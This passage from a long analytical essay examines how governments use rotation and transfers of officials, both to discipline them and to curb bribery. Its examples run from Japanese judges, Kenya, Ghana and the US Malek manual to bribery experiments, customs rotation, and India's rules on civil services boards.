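| Ruled that Japan's armed forces or US bases were unconstitutional | 47 | 5 | Up to four fewer years in prestigious posts |
| Struck down electoral districts that favoured rural voters, before 1984 | 89 | 7 | More time in branch offices |
| Granted injunctions against the national government, 1961–70 | 130 | 42 | Up to 1.2 fewer years in prestigious posts per injunction |
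| Had joined the Young Jurists League | 501 | 140 | First post with personnel duties about 11 months later |

The figures for prestigious posts are upper limits, since a judge who would never have held such a post could not lose one. The delay for League members is small compared with the average wait of nearly 22 years. It may also have cost them money, since some observers believe that judges get their first personnel duties only after reaching a certain step on the pay scale. In 1989 that scale ran from 494,000 to 1,115,000 yen a month for full judges.

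Ramseyer and Rasmusen's best evidence of a political motive is that the penalties followed the LDP's interests. The party relied on over-represented rural districts into the 1970s, but its leaders later decided to court urban voters instead. Judges who struck down these districts were penalized before the change but not after it. Judges who granted injunctions against local governments, many of which the LDP didn't control, also faced no visible penalty.

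Both comparisons are weaker than they first seem. The Supreme Court and the party's leaders changed their positions on electoral districts together, so a Secretariat that only wanted judges to follow the Supreme Court would have acted in much the same way. For injunctions, the estimated penalties at the national and local levels are so imprecise that the gap between them could easily be due to chance.

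Ramseyer and Rasmusen also used one-tailed tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction and so need less evidence to find one. Under the more usual two-tailed tests, the results for the armed forces, for granting injunctions and for League membership would all narrowly miss the 5% threshold. The result for electoral districts would pass, but it depends on seven judges. All four results point in the same direction, which is more persuasive than the significance of any one of them.

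In *Measuring Judicial Independence Reconsidered*, Fukumoto and Masuyama (2015) criticise how Ramseyer and Rasmusen's work on the League handled judges who never reached the senior post. In the 2001 version, Ramseyer and Rasmusen dropped 164 judges who had quit or died early. They treated another 83, who left after more than 20 years, as if they had reached the post on the day they left. Fukumoto and Masuyama avoided such guesses by using survival analysis, which counts these judges as not yet promoted when they left. Ramseyer and Rasmusen argued that their shortcuts would hide discrimination rather than create it, because League members made up a third of the 83 but only 28% of the main sample. That is a fair reason to trust the direction of their result, but not its size.

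### Were politicians behind it?

Haley accepts that senior judges withheld good postings from judges who defied precedent. But he points out that Ramseyer and Rasmusen offer no evidence that any politician intervened in a judge's posting or promotion in the thirty years they studied. They reply that senior judges do what politicians want without being asked, as a good butler does for his master. Haley considers this theory almost impossible to disprove because it treats the lack of instructions as normal.

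It is also hard to tell whose wishes the Secretariat was following. Senior judges were conservative, and Haley thinks most voters shared the LDP's views on many of these disputes. For example, judges who struck down a ban on door-to-door campaigning went against the LDP, Supreme Court precedent and, Haley suspects, voters who didn't want candidates at their door. Isolating the party's influence would require cases in which the LDP and senior judges wanted different things.

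Haley adds that the punishments were mild. He counts two rulings against Japan's defence policy, in 1959 and 1973, each by three judges. None of the six lost his post. One resigned three years later, perhaps under pressure, but all three judges from the 1973 case served for more than 15 more years. No more than 50 of the 140 League members had worse careers than the average judge, whereas one would expect about 70 if they were typical judges. But Haley himself calls them some of the most talented judges of their generation, so they should have done better than average anyway.

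Even mild penalties may have changed how other judges ruled. After the 1960s, injunctions against the government became rare. Ramseyer and Rasmusen found only 20 reported district court decisions granting them from 1971 to 1980, and 17 from 1981 to 1997. They see this as a reasonable response to the career penalty. But these figures count only injunctions granted, so plaintiffs may also have brought fewer or weaker cases.

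The LDP's loss of power in 1993 provided another test. If its politicians had been directing the Secretariat, left-wing judges might have expected better treatment once other parties governed. In their 2005 paper, Ramseyer and Rasmusen found surprisingly little change in which judges did well. This fits Haley's picture of a conservative service that runs itself. The test isn't decisive, however, because the LDP led the government again by 1996, and a new government can't replace the Supreme Court quickly.

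By then Ramseyer and Rasmusen were defending the system. They argued that judges who all face the same incentives give predictable rulings, so people can settle disputes without going to court. They called the political drawback "trivial" because most cases concern matters like traffic accidents and debts. In *The Japanese Judiciary*, Ramseyer (2019) moves still closer to Haley's view, describing a "largely honest and meritocratic" service in which postings mostly reward good work. He argues that the Secretariat can punish judges for opposition politics but seldom sees a need to, because of who chooses to become a judge.

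Both sides therefore agree that whoever assigns the posts can discipline judges who have secure jobs. They disagree about whether that power belonged to the judges in the Secretariat or, through them, to the LDP. Charles Kades, the American lawyer who oversaw the drafting of Japan's constitution during the Allied occupation, foresaw the first possibility in 1946, when he warned that the proposed Supreme Court might become a "judicial oligarchy". The drafters responded by giving the cabinet the formal power to appoint judges, but the cabinet has left the choice of career judges to the Secretariat, and Haley concedes that Kades was right to that extent. The courts' independence from politicians didn't give individual judges much independence from their seniors.

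### Kenya: loyal officers where elections were close

President Daniel arap Moi won Kenya's multiparty elections in 1992 and 1997, which followed years of one-party rule. The officers who ran local security could help him by breaking up opposition rallies or intimidating voters, but only if they were willing. Hassan (2017), in *The Strategic Shuffle*, used data on 8,000 local security appointments in the 1990s to study how Moi dealt with this problem.

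Hassan argues that a ruler in this position considers two things when posting officers: how much an area matters to the election and how much an officer would gain if the ruler won. In Kenya, where presidents tended to favour their own ethnic groups, officers from Moi's group had the most to gain. Hassan found that these officers tended to be posted to areas that Moi could either win or lose, while officers from groups associated with the opposition were kept out of them. An officer's loyalty mattered less in places where the result was certain.

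This is selection, in the terms used earlier for India, because the president didn't need to threaten officers who already wanted him to win. It also resembles Iyer and Mani's finding that new Chief Ministers replaced District Officers mainly where they had no friendly legislators. In both countries, leaders saved their most trusted officials for places where they couldn't rely on other support.

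In later work on Kenya since independence, Hassan also considers officers' ties to the places where they serve. An officer with local friends and relatives knows the area and can win people over, but may be reluctant to use force against them. A president who expects to need force therefore has reason to send outsiders and move them before they form attachments. Rotation meant to prevent bribery can also break ties that would keep an official from hurting people.

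The main difficulty with Hassan's evidence is that ethnicity is only a proxy for loyalty, as caste was in Uttar Pradesh. Some of Moi's co-ethnics must have disliked him, and some officers from other groups must have depended on him. A president might also send trusted officers to contested areas to prevent violence he expects there. The appointments show where the president wanted people he could trust, but establishing what he wanted them to do requires other evidence, such as where officers broke up rallies.

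### Ghana: threats and procurement

In *Unprincipled Principals*, Brierley (2020) studies how officials in Ghana behave under threat, using a survey of 864 bureaucrats in 80 randomly chosen local governments. She argues that more political control over officials can increase corruption when politicians need campaign money and few institutions restrain them. A politician can't easily steal from a construction contract alone, because career civil servants draw up the tender, record the bids and certify the work.

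Brierley found that officials in Ghana were more likely to help politicians engage in corruption when they thought politicians had more discretionary control over them. The usual threat was a transfer. The International Growth Centre's summary of the research, *Procurement mismanagement and the politicisation of bureaucratic transfers in Ghana*, reports that nearly half of the officials surveyed were involved in abuses, often because senior figures threatened to send them to less desirable districts.

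Officials have reasons not to admit to this, so Brierley used a list experiment, in which one group reads a list of harmless statements and reports only how many are true. A second group gets the same list plus one sensitive statement, such as "politicians transfer officials who refuse to break the rules." If the first group's average were 1.5 and the second's 1.9, that would mean about 40% of officials agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody could tell which ones.

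This protects people who answer honestly, but the survey measures only what officials believe. Those who helped to rig a contract might prefer to think they had no choice. Officials who have taken part in corruption may also notice politicians' power more than others, which would produce the same correlation even if the threat didn't cause the corruption. Still, the survey includes direct questions about pressure, which career records like India's can't show.

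Such a threat can fail. In early 2017, according to the International Growth Centre's *Local government corruption in Ghana*, a Member of Parliament tried to have a police officer transferred to the hinterland while the officer was trying to close an unlicensed broadcaster that was one of the MP's donors. The officer hired a lawyer, who persuaded the President's advisory board to revoke the transfer. Few officials would have the money or nerve to fight a transfer this way over an ordinary contract.

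Brierley (2018) reports that officials faced threats of transfer from senior local bureaucrats as well as from the chief executives of local governments, who are political appointees. She recommends taking politics out of transfers, but, as with Wade's canal engineers, doing so could give senior officials more power.

In *The Co-opted State*, Brierley explains why politicians might support hiring on merit and still insist on controlling officials' careers. Competent officials carry out policies better, but they may be less loyal. Politicians who control officials' later careers can hire able people and obtain loyalty when they need it. If Brierley is right, a more demanding entrance examination could improve the service without making it harder for politicians to control.

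### The United States: transfers meant to make people resign

In the United States, President Richard Nixon's White House personnel office produced an unusually explicit account of how to use transfers against officials. The Federal Political Personnel Manual, better known as the "Malek manual" after the office's head, Fred Malek, claimed that career employees sabotaged the president's policies out of loyalty to the party that controlled Congress, while sincerely believing that they were loyal to the government. Malek also ran a secret "Responsiveness Program" to put political allies in career jobs, according to Government Executive's *The other time an administration sought a ‘more responsive’ federal workforce* (2024).

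The Senate committee that investigated Watergate printed the manual. One section advised managers to research an unwanted employee's background and find a part of the country where that person would rather resign than live. In the manual's example, an employee in Boston has family and financial ties there, so the manager offers a promotion to a job in Dallas. Another technique was to give someone with a family a job that required constant travel to small towns.

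Laws against demotion don't protect an employee who is promoted to Dallas with a better title and more pay. The manager also doesn't need the employee to do anything in Dallas, or even to go there, because the manual's transfers succeeded when officials left the government. In India and Ghana, by contrast, the threat of transfer works best if officials comply and stay where they are.

The exposure of these practices contributed to the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, and two years later the new Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) ruled on a similar case. The Department of Agriculture had ordered an employee named Ketterer to move to Kansas City, which the MSPB record describes as the fourth transfer. An official new to the case heard his objections and suggested dismissing him, offering him a higher-grade position or leaving him where he was instead. Department employees knew Kansas City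 as a "dumping ground" for people whom managers couldn't remove by normal means, according to FedSmith (2019). The board held that the department had not shown a genuine reason for the move, and that agencies may not use reassignment as a "veil" for forcing someone out.

Such cases are hard to win. An employee who refuses to move must usually risk being fired and then argue that management had no legitimate reason for the order. Government Executive's *Heck No, We Won't Go* (2002) called this course "perilous and often unsuccessful". Many agencies promise to consider personal hardship, but the board has held that this promise doesn't oblige them to accept any excuse.

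The 1978 act also created the Senior Executive Service, a group of top managers who are mostly career officials. Section 3395 of Title 5 of the US Code gives career executives some protection against sudden moves. An agency must give them 15 days' written notice of a reassignment. If the new job is outside the executive's commuting area, the agency must consult the executive first and give 60 days' written notice. An agency generally can't reassign career executives against their will for 120 days after a new agency head takes office or a new political appointee becomes their direct supervisor. But the law allows an agency to remove an executive who refuses a valid reassignment.

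These rules control when a transfer happens, and they give a new agency head time to see what an executive can do before deciding whether to move them. After waiting four months, the agency head can still transfer the executive to a post that the executive will hate.

### Reassignments since 2025

On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump told agency heads to reassign senior executives where necessary so that their skills and assignments suited his agenda. Within days, the Justice Department moved more than a dozen senior career officials. It sent several of them, including experts in national security and international affairs, to a new group on "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with federal immigration enforcement. The head of the department's public corruption section resigned instead of joining it. The Senate hadn't yet confirmed a new Attorney General, so the 120-day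 waiting period for such transfers that would follow her appointment had not begun.

At the start of April, the Department of Health and Human Services offered several senior health officials jobs in the Indian Health Service, which provides care to Native Americans, in places such as Alaska and Montana. The officials included Jeanne Marrazzo, who directed the national institute for research on infectious diseases. The department said the service needed experienced people. The service did lack them, but it's hard to see why the director of a research institute near Washington would be an obvious choice. The new secretary had been in office for less than seven weeks, but the waiting period after a secretary's arrival covers only involuntary moves, and the department framed these as offers.

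The government's supporters argue that it needs this power to carry out the policies voters chose. The America First Policy Institute's *Tales From the Swamp* accuses career staff in Trump's first term of withholding information, delaying work and refusing to implement policies. The institute campaigns for Trump's agenda, and it chose examples that support its case. Even so, any elected government could reasonably be concerned about the problem it describes. Moving an official who refuses to carry out a lawful policy is different from moving one who might investigate the government's allies, but the transfer order can look the same.

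Transfers may become less important in the United States if the government can dismiss employees instead of moving them. In February 2026, after receiving 40,500 public comments, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued a final rule to make it easier to remove career staff. OPM argued that agencies needed a practical way to remove employees who bring partisanship into their work, engage in corruption or otherwise fail to uphold merit principles.

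### When a regular schedule hides a selective move

Most American career officials don't rotate between cities, so an unexpected order to move across the country needs an explanation. The MSPB could therefore protect Ketterer by asking what work needed doing in Kansas City and why he should be the one to do it.

A Japanese judge who receives a bad posting has a weaker argument that it was a punishment, because the move comes on schedule and somebody has to work in the branch offices. Even judges in good standing spend time there. The Secretariat can therefore punish a judge without breaking the schedule or giving a reason, and the judge may never know whether the posting was a punishment. Ramseyer and Rasmusen had to examine the careers of hundreds of judges to look for a pattern, and other scholars still dispute their findings.

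The schedule makes it harder to remove a judge in the middle of a trial without attracting attention. But the Secretariat still chooses which judges go to Tokyo and which go to a branch office, so it can reward or punish them for their rulings.

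## Does rotation reduce bribery, and what can those who run it do with it?

Japan's courts move judges partly to prevent corruption, and many governments rotate police, procurement and customs officers for the same reason. The idea relies on bribes being unenforceable in court. A firm that pays for a permit can't sue if the official never issues it, and an official who issues the permit first can't sue if the firm doesn't pay. Each could also report the other. Two people who expect to do business for years can accept these risks, because whoever cheats loses all the later deals.

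Rotation stops an official and a firm from making further deals. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, argued that an official who won't meet a firm again has less reason to repay a gift, that firms will realise this, and that they will find it hard to predict how a stranger will react to an offer. A new official may also discover what the last one did. *Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China's Anticorruption Enforcement* (2017) cites a study of American forest rangers, which found that a ranger might hide malpractice from his superiors but not from his successor, who had good reason to report it to avoid sharing the blame.

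These arguments apply mainly to bribes that depend on trust. An official who demands money from every lorry driver at a border post can start on the first day of a new posting. Bribery also occurs in one-off deals. As Abbink points out, cities have bribed members of the International Olympic Committee to win the Games, although a city and a member have no further business together after the vote.

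Governments adopted rotation long before anyone tested it. China's imperial dynasties kept civil servants out of their home provinces and usually moved them after three years. A German federal directive of 17 June 1998 on preventing corruption required employees in vulnerable areas, such as procurement, to move every five years, according to *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review by the anti-corruption research centre U4. In 2003 the members of the World Customs Organization adopted the Revised Arusha Declaration, which recommends rotating assignments and, "in certain circumstances, regular relocation of staff". By 2016, 13 of the 20 countries that reported to a G20 working group said they rotated customs staff.

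### Abbink's bribery experiment

Abbink tested whether rotation reduces bribery in March 1999 with 54 people at the University of Bonn, most of them students. Half played firms and half officials for 30 rounds. The instructions used neutral language and never mentioned bribery.

In each round, a firm could offer an official between 1 and 9 talers, the experiment's currency. Making an offer cost the firm 2 talers, even if the official refused it. If the official accepted, the firm paid the sum and the official received three times as much. The official then made either an honest decision or one that favoured the firm. Favouring the firm also took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session, which was more than the pair could gain between them. The payoffs for the pair, with no bribe and with a bribe of 6 talers, were:

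| Bribe | Official decides honestly | Official favours the firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Firm 36, official 36 | Firm 56, official 30 |
| 6 talers, accepted | Firm 28, official 54 | Firm 48, official 48 |

Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop playing. A pair that exchanged a bribe in all 30 rounds would face a total risk of about 9%.

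An official who has accepted 6 talers does better by deciding honestly, and a firm that foresees this should offer nothing. But if the two will meet again, the official gains 6 talers by cheating once, and then earns 36 talers a round instead of 48 if the firm stops paying. (In theory, cooperation should still unravel backwards from the known last round, but people in experiments often cooperate anyway.)

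Abbink compared officials and firms who got a new random pairing each round with 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment.

| Result | Same pair for 30 rounds | New pairing each round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds in which the official favoured the firm | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Average earnings per person per round | 29.59 talers | 32.22 talers |

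With rotation, bribe offers fell by 44% and damaging decisions by 67%. Damaging decisions fell further because officials also became less likely to favour a firm that had made an offer, but they were not clearly more likely to refuse the money. Rotation seems to have worked by making officials unreliable partners, some of whom kept the bribe and gave nothing in return.

The effect is large, but a government may not be able to reproduce it. Abbink calls the matching procedure "idealised", since no administration could give a firm a different official every time. Under Germany's five-year rule, a firm that needed a decision every month could meet the same official 60 times, twice as often as the fixed pairs in the experiment. Rotation on that schedule may leave plenty of time for a corrupt relationship to form and become profitable.

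Later experiments also found fewer corrupt decisions under rotation, but not always for the same reason. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle*, Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2021) studied officials who had committed to returning the favour if they took a bribe. Rotation didn't change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer damaging decisions. Fišar and colleagues explain why firms kept offering bribes with a model in which people don't always choose their best option, but make a mistake less often when they would lose more by it.

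*Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* reports a similar experiment that Bühren ran in both countries. Under rotation, officials in both countries were less likely to return the favour after a bribe. German firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. Chinese firms changed their behaviour less, which Bühren attributes to *guanxi*, a tradition of strong social ties that may lead people to expect even a stranger to return a favour. That explanation is tentative, because the two groups could have differed in many other ways.

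### Brokers who stay while officials move

Firms may be able to use a broker instead of getting to know each new official themselves. *Staff rotation, connection building and intermediaries in corrupt transactions* (Bayar, 2013) models favours that are illegal in themselves, such as permission to build in a forbidden zone. Asking a stranger for such a favour is dangerous, so the client first has to befriend the official. This effort is wasted if the official turns out to be honest or moves away too soon. A broker can befriend the official once and sell the connection to many clients.

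Suppose it costs 100 to befriend an official, and ten builders each want one favour a year, worth 30 to that builder after the bribe and the risk. A connection brings a builder 150 if officials stay for five years, but only 60 if they stay for two, so no builder will pay for one when terms are that short. But a broker who befriends the official and charges each builder 10 per favour would collect 200 in those two years. The broker would break even if officials moved every year, and would give up if they moved more often.

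According to U4, Bayar's model shows that rotation can sometimes increase corruption. Bayar does suggest this, but the formal results suggest the opposite, because more frequent rotation makes a broker's business less profitable too. In the example above, the broker is also cheaper when officials stay for five years, at 50 per builder instead of 100. Rotation would therefore increase bribery only if it led builders who had managed without brokers to start using them, and the brokers then attracted new clients who needed just one favour and would never have befriended an official themselves.

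That could happen in customs, where traders already employ agents to deal with officials. In another model, Hasker and Okten (2008) found that traditional methods of fighting corruption can increase corruption when there are brokers. A government could try to rotate staff too fast for brokers to keep up, but Bayar warns that officials would then have little time to learn their jobs.

### Nobody scheduled the rotation in the laboratory

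In Abbink's experiment, a computer paired people at random. Every official had the same job on the same terms, and nothing officials did could affect whom they met next, so nobody could sell an official a good post or threaten one with a bad post.

Superiors usually decide who gets which post, so rotation may break an official's ties to local firms while leaving the tie to superiors intact. An official who moves every three years in a 30-year career has about ten postings, and each one gives a superior a chance to reward or punish them.

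A corrupt superior could also restore the trust that rotation is meant to destroy. A firm that has dealt with the superior for years doesn't need to know the new official if the superior can promise that the official will cooperate. The superior would act much like Bayar's broker but wouldn't need to befriend each newcomer, because officials already have a reason to please whoever chooses their next post.

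The experiments therefore measure how bribery changes when rotation weakens the tie between official and firm without giving anyone power over the official. They don't show whether the weaker tie or the added power would have the larger effect in a real administration. An experiment could test this by adding a third player who assigns officials to better and worse posts and earns money when they favour a firm. If bribery still fell as much as it did in Bonn, there would be less reason to worry about who runs the rotation.

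Rotation rules may not apply to senior staff. A study of European Union border agencies by Gounev and colleagues, which U4 cites, found that Poland and Bulgaria exempted high-ranking officials from rotation, while Estonia and Lithuania made it compulsory only for them. If the exempt officials decide where their juniors go, firms have a strong reason to build lasting ties with those officials rather than with the juniors.

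### How superiors and insiders have used rotation

U4 describes several ways rotation can encourage corruption, though the quality of the evidence varies. Langseth and colleagues warned in 1997 that corrupt senior officials could use rotation to punish subordinates who resist corruption. They were making a theoretical point, not reporting a finding about a particular administration.

In Benin, customs officers reportedly paid bribes to get lucrative posts, then took more bribes in those posts, partly to recover the money. This closely resembles the market in canal posts that Wade described in India. U4's sourcing for the finding is confused, because it has a 2003 article citing a 2006 study. U4 also cites the 2003 article for the argument that officers who don't know where they will go next may take as much as they can while they hold a good post. Rotation could then lead to faster extortion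 even if nobody sells the posts.

The Turkish national police rotated officers between regions partly to weaken their ties to local communities and discourage collusion along ethnic lines. Superiors also used the moves to reward and punish. Most officers in Onder's 2015 study thought the policy was often applied unfairly. One admitted getting a false health report from a doctor to avoid a posting he thought his superiors had planned as a demotion for political reasons. Officers may call any posting they dislike unfair, so we can't tell from the study how many moves were political.

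Some governments have openly combined the two uses. Gounev and colleagues found that three-quarters of the border agencies they studied had rotation policies, and that some agencies also relocated staff to punish petty corruption that didn't justify dismissal. Moving a customs officer who took a small bribe may be reasonable, but, as with Japan's judges, it makes it hard to tell a punishment from a routine move.

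In 2016 Romania repealed compulsory rotation for sensitive posts in public institutions, reportedly in part because people associated it with the punitive transfers of the communist era. This suggests that a government may struggle to present rotation as a neutral precaution where people remember it as a punishment, though it doesn't show that Romanian managers were still using it that way.

In Mexico, a secretary in the customs administration sold a "secret rotation schedule" to organised criminal groups, which could then see which officers were working where. Someone who can read a schedule may therefore profit from it without having the power to change it. The sale also defeated one purpose of rotation, making it hard for bribers to predict who will be on duty.

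This risk extends to other forms of rotation. Customs administrations can also change shifts at random or draw lots to decide which officer examines which shipment. The Arusha Declaration recommends both relocation and random allocation of examinations. A random draw is much closer to Abbink's experiment than a new posting every few years is, and it gives superiors less room to choose. But it works only if nobody can see the result early or secretly change it, and it doesn't decide who works at the border post.

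The World Customs Organization acknowledges that favouritism and political loyalty can influence transfers, and advises its members to make rotation transparent and free of bias. That advice is sensible, but publishing the rotation policy is different from publishing the schedule. If a customs service announced a year in advance who would be inspecting cargo, favouritism would be easier to spot, but smugglers would also get for free the information they had to buy in Mexico.

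### Does rotation work outside the laboratory?

In 2017, Borges and colleagues looked for field research on rotation as an anti-corruption measure and, according to U4, found no qualitative or quantitative studies of its effects. U4 has since found mostly suggestive evidence.

Moldova's customs administration moved 168 people in the second half of 2002. It reported that after 80% of the staff at the office in Cahul had changed, the office collected more revenue in one week than in the previous month. But this is the administration's own account of one office over a very short period. The volume of trade may have changed, or officers may have behaved better for a while because they knew headquarters was watching. In Kenya, 70% of 107 customs workers agreed that rotation had increased revenue, but their opinions are weaker evidence than revenue figures would be.

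Rotation has also reportedly failed in some places. In Shenzhen, a city in southern China, several rounds of rotation did not stop bribery in a customs division, because the division had copied its practices from other divisions. Moving staff between offices does little good if officials in all of them take bribes in the same way. Begovic and Mijatovic, who studied Serbian customs, reported that corrupt networks in the 1990s adapted quickly when officers moved to new border crossings. They still concluded that rotation was generally effective, and recommended it for places with a lot of corruption, where the benefits were most likely to justify the disruption.

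### Rotation in China's provinces

*Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization* reports a larger test with data on China's 31 provincial-level units from 1998 to 2013. The Communist Party rotates senior officials between provinces, partly to detach them from local networks. If this works, provinces with more outsiders among their leaders should punish more corrupt officials.

The study looked at each province's standing committee, the 10 to 15 people who run the province. It counted members as outsiders if they had spent more of their careers outside the province than in it. On average, outsiders held 62% of the seats in Hainan but about 20% in Shanghai and Liaoning. The study measured enforcement by the number of senior officials that the Party disciplined, and the number that state prosecutors investigated, per 10,000 public employees.

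The share of outsiders had no statistically significant effect on either number, but signals from the Party's leaders in Beijing did affect enforcement. The Party's central discipline agency publishes a communiqué each year, and the study treated a longer text as a sign that the leadership wanted more enforcement. When the communiqué grew from an average of 3,156 words to its maximum of 4,468, the Party disciplined 0.39 more senior officials per 10,000 public employees. Prosecutors' investigations also rose, but by less.

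The study measured punishments, not bribes, so it doesn't show that rotation failed to reduce corruption. If outsiders were stricter but also deterred officials from taking bribes, the two effects on the number of cases could cancel out. The study used land sales, property investment and education spending to adjust for the underlying level of corruption, but these are rough substitutes. It also concerns a province's top leaders, who don't normally handle a firm's permit or inspect its cargo.

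The result still casts doubt on the idea that moving officials frees them to act against corruption. One plausible explanation is that the Party centre controls the careers of both local leaders and outsiders. If both know that the centre wants more corruption cases this year, both have a reason to provide them, and an outsider's detachment from local networks may make little difference. Party rules also make it an offence for officials to resist a decision on their own appointment or transfer, so the agency that investigates corruption can punish them for refusing to move.

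The study also notes that anti-corruption campaigns let the Party's general secretary remove rivals and fill the vacancies with supporters. A campaign could therefore punish genuinely corrupt people and still strengthen the control of whoever chooses which of them to investigate and who replaces them.

### Rotation in international organisations

International organisations are more open about wanting control. Heinzel and Tobin found in *Managing Turnover* that 45 of the 54 main organisations working in international development refer to rotation or staff mobility in public documents. Its purposes include preventing corruption and stopping staff from "going native", or identifying more with the government they work with than with headquarters. Rotation here is partly meant to make staff depend less on local partners and more on their employer.

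The World Bank has good reasons to rotate its staff. The countries that fund it expect staff to be impartial, and someone who has spent ten years working with one government may find it hard to criticise a failing project. But the Bank also needs people who know a country well and have earned its officials' trust. Heinzel and Tobin cite two earlier studies in which projects at the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank did worse when their team leaders changed. This may be partly because people often leave projects that are going badly.

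Planned moves may do less harm than sudden ones. In other work, Heinzel and Tobin found that unexpected departures of World Bank team leaders were associated with worse procurement and more complaints to the Bank's Inspection Panel. They suggest that governments and contractors can exploit a gap in supervision. They have designed an experiment to separate the effects of timing from those of a poor handover or a difficult country. Bank staff will judge the prospects of imaginary projects, so the experiment will measure what experienced staff expect, which may differ from what happens.

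The World Bank's rotation policy, known as the 3-5-7 rule, is much more specific about when staff should move than about where they should go. Staff should stay in an assignment for at least three years and look for a new one by the fifth. After seven years, managers actively help to move them.

Clark, Dolan and Hanson (2025), in *Individuals in Institutions*, studied 3,643 World Bank team leaders and 431 resident representatives of the International Monetary Fund. They found that people with Western nationalities, advanced degrees from elite universities or experience at very large companies tended to work with richer and more powerful countries. They argue that managers assign staff this way to win those countries' cooperation, because governments judge how much an organisation values them partly by the status of the person it sends.

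Limodio (2021) found in *Bureaucrat Allocation in the Public Sector* that the World Bank's best-performing staff tended to work with countries where projects did badly. This doesn't necessarily contradict Clark and colleagues, who measured staff members' backgrounds, while Limodio measured how well their projects turned out. A manager might send a prestigious economist to a powerful government and a very effective one to a government that needs more help. Staff preferences could also produce some of these patterns, if people with the most impressive CVs can most easily get the postings they want.

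Neither study shows managers using postings to influence a particular decision. Clark and colleagues looked at projects on which the organisation and the government both want a capable person. They point out that when staff have to check whether a country is following the rules, its government might prefer someone less able or more willing to ignore violations. A manager who wanted to do that government a favour could conveniently appoint such a person at a scheduled rotation, when the previous one was due to leave anyway.

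## What has limited the power to transfer?

Even when rotation is planned, someone must choose each official's next post. India's courts have tried to restrain politicians who make that choice by giving officials a minimum tenure and requiring governments to consult a board before moving them. Other schemes replace that choice with a rule, such as letting the tax inspector with the best results pick a post first.

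### Two Supreme Court judgments

In September 2006, the Supreme Court of India's *Prakash Singh & Ors Vs. Union of India and Ors* (2006) gave governments seven orders on police reform. States had to keep their police chief, district police heads and station heads in post for at least two years. They also had to choose the police chief from a shortlist of three senior officers drawn up by the commission that recruits the IAS. Each state needed a Police Establishment Board of the police chief and four other senior officers to decide transfers of officers up to the rank of deputy superintendent. A government could interfere only in exceptional cases, and had to record its reasons. For higher ranks, the board could only make recommendations.

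K. Ashok Vardhan Shetty argues in *Why SC ruling in 2006 on police reforms must be reconsidered* that the states should ask a larger bench of judges to set the judgment aside, because this would restore democratic accountability and the states' control over their own police. His objection has some force, since voters can remove a minister but not a board of police officers.

In 2011, several retired civil servants asked the court for similar protection for the civil services, including an independent board to advise on postings, a fixed tenure, and a requirement that officials record instructions from politicians and businesses. The central and state governments replied that an independent board would intrude on the work of ministers accountable to the people and leave officials answering to two authorities.

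In October 2013, the Supreme Court of India granted part of what the retired officials wanted in *T.S.R. Subramanian & Ors. Versus Union of India & Ors*. It agreed that state governments often moved officials "at the whims and fancies of the executive head", and told governments to set a minimum tenure within three months. But it refused to order an independent board, saying that retired people, "howsoever eminent", should not guide transfers unless a legislature had passed a law allowing it. Until Parliament passed such a law, it told governments to set up boards of senior serving officers, whose advice they could overrule if they recorded their reasons.

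The court gave IAS officers weaker protection than junior police officers, because an IAS board only advises. It had good reason to expect little from such boards, since its judgment quotes the Hota Committee's 2004 finding that those already operating in some states had mostly "merely formalized the wishes of their Chief Ministers". The committee wanted statutory boards and an ombudsman who could award compensation to officers moved early without good reason, but the court ordered neither.

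The order on oral instructions requires an official who acts on a spoken instruction to record it in the file, which could have helped expose politically motivated transfers. If a minister asks for a land permit and moves the official a month after a refusal, a note of the request would give outsiders evidence they usually lack to connect the request with the transfer. However, writing the note may provoke the transfer it was supposed to prevent.

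### Who sits on the boards

The central government added the new requirements to the IAS rules in January 2014. The Department of Personnel and Training's *Indian Administrative Service (Cadre) Amendment Rules, 2014* (2014) set a minimum tenure of two years and told each state to form a Civil Services Board with three members:

- the Chief Secretary, who chairs it
- the most senior Additional Chief Secretary, or an officer of similar rank
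- the head of the state's personnel department, who acts as its secretary

The board's three members are serving officials who owe their present posts to the state government and may want another from it. The Chief Secretary, who chairs the board, also signs the transfer orders, and so may be judging a move that he or she has already discussed with the Chief Minister. A Chief Minister who dislikes the board's advice can overrule it, or can change the board's members by appointing other officials to those three offices.

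Serving officials know their colleagues' work and can warn a Chief Minister that a transfer would wreck a programme. They might give that warning more freely if they didn't depend on the person receiving it. In 2008 the Second Administrative Reforms Commission proposed a civil services authority for the central government, made up of eminent people from public life and the professions and chosen by a committee of the Prime Minister and the Leader of the Opposition. The central government instead uses a board of its own senior officials. The Department of Personnel and Training's *Constitution of Civil Services Board (CSB) for the year 2025-26* (2025) assigns four of the board's five seats to the holders of particular offices.

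A board of officials could also take power from ministers without making other officials much safer. Several of Kerala's ministers have already complained about a Chief Secretary who moved officers without telling them. An officer who fears the Chief Secretary gains little from giving more influence over postings to a board that the Chief Secretary chairs.

### How a government can still move someone early

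The two-year minimum doesn't apply if an officer retires, is promoted, goes on deputation outside the state or starts training that lasts more than two months. The exceptions are sensible, but a government has some influence over the last three. It could promote an inconvenient officer out of a post, much as the Nixon White House's manual suggested offering an unwanted employee a better job in Dallas.

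The minimum term also applies only to "cadre posts", those on each state's official list of posts that normally only IAS officers may fill. The state government sets the length of the term for other posts.

If none of the exceptions applies, the government can still move an officer early on the board's recommendation. In 2014 the rules made this fairly demanding, but the Department of Personnel and Training's *Indian Administrative Service (Cadre) Second Amendment Rules, 2016* (2016) removed most of the board's duties:

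| Step in an early transfer | Rules of January 2014 | Rules since April 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding out the reasons | The board must ask the department for a detailed justification | The board may ask for information |
| Hearing the officer | The board must obtain the officer's views | No such duty |
| Deciding what to recommend | The board must satisfy itself that the reasons are good | No such duty |
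| Departing from the board's advice | The government may reject it, with recorded reasons | The government may amend, modify or reject it, with written reasons |
| Reporting to the central government | Every quarter, with details of the officers and the reasons for moving them early | Every year, with meeting dates, the number of officers transferred and their tenures |

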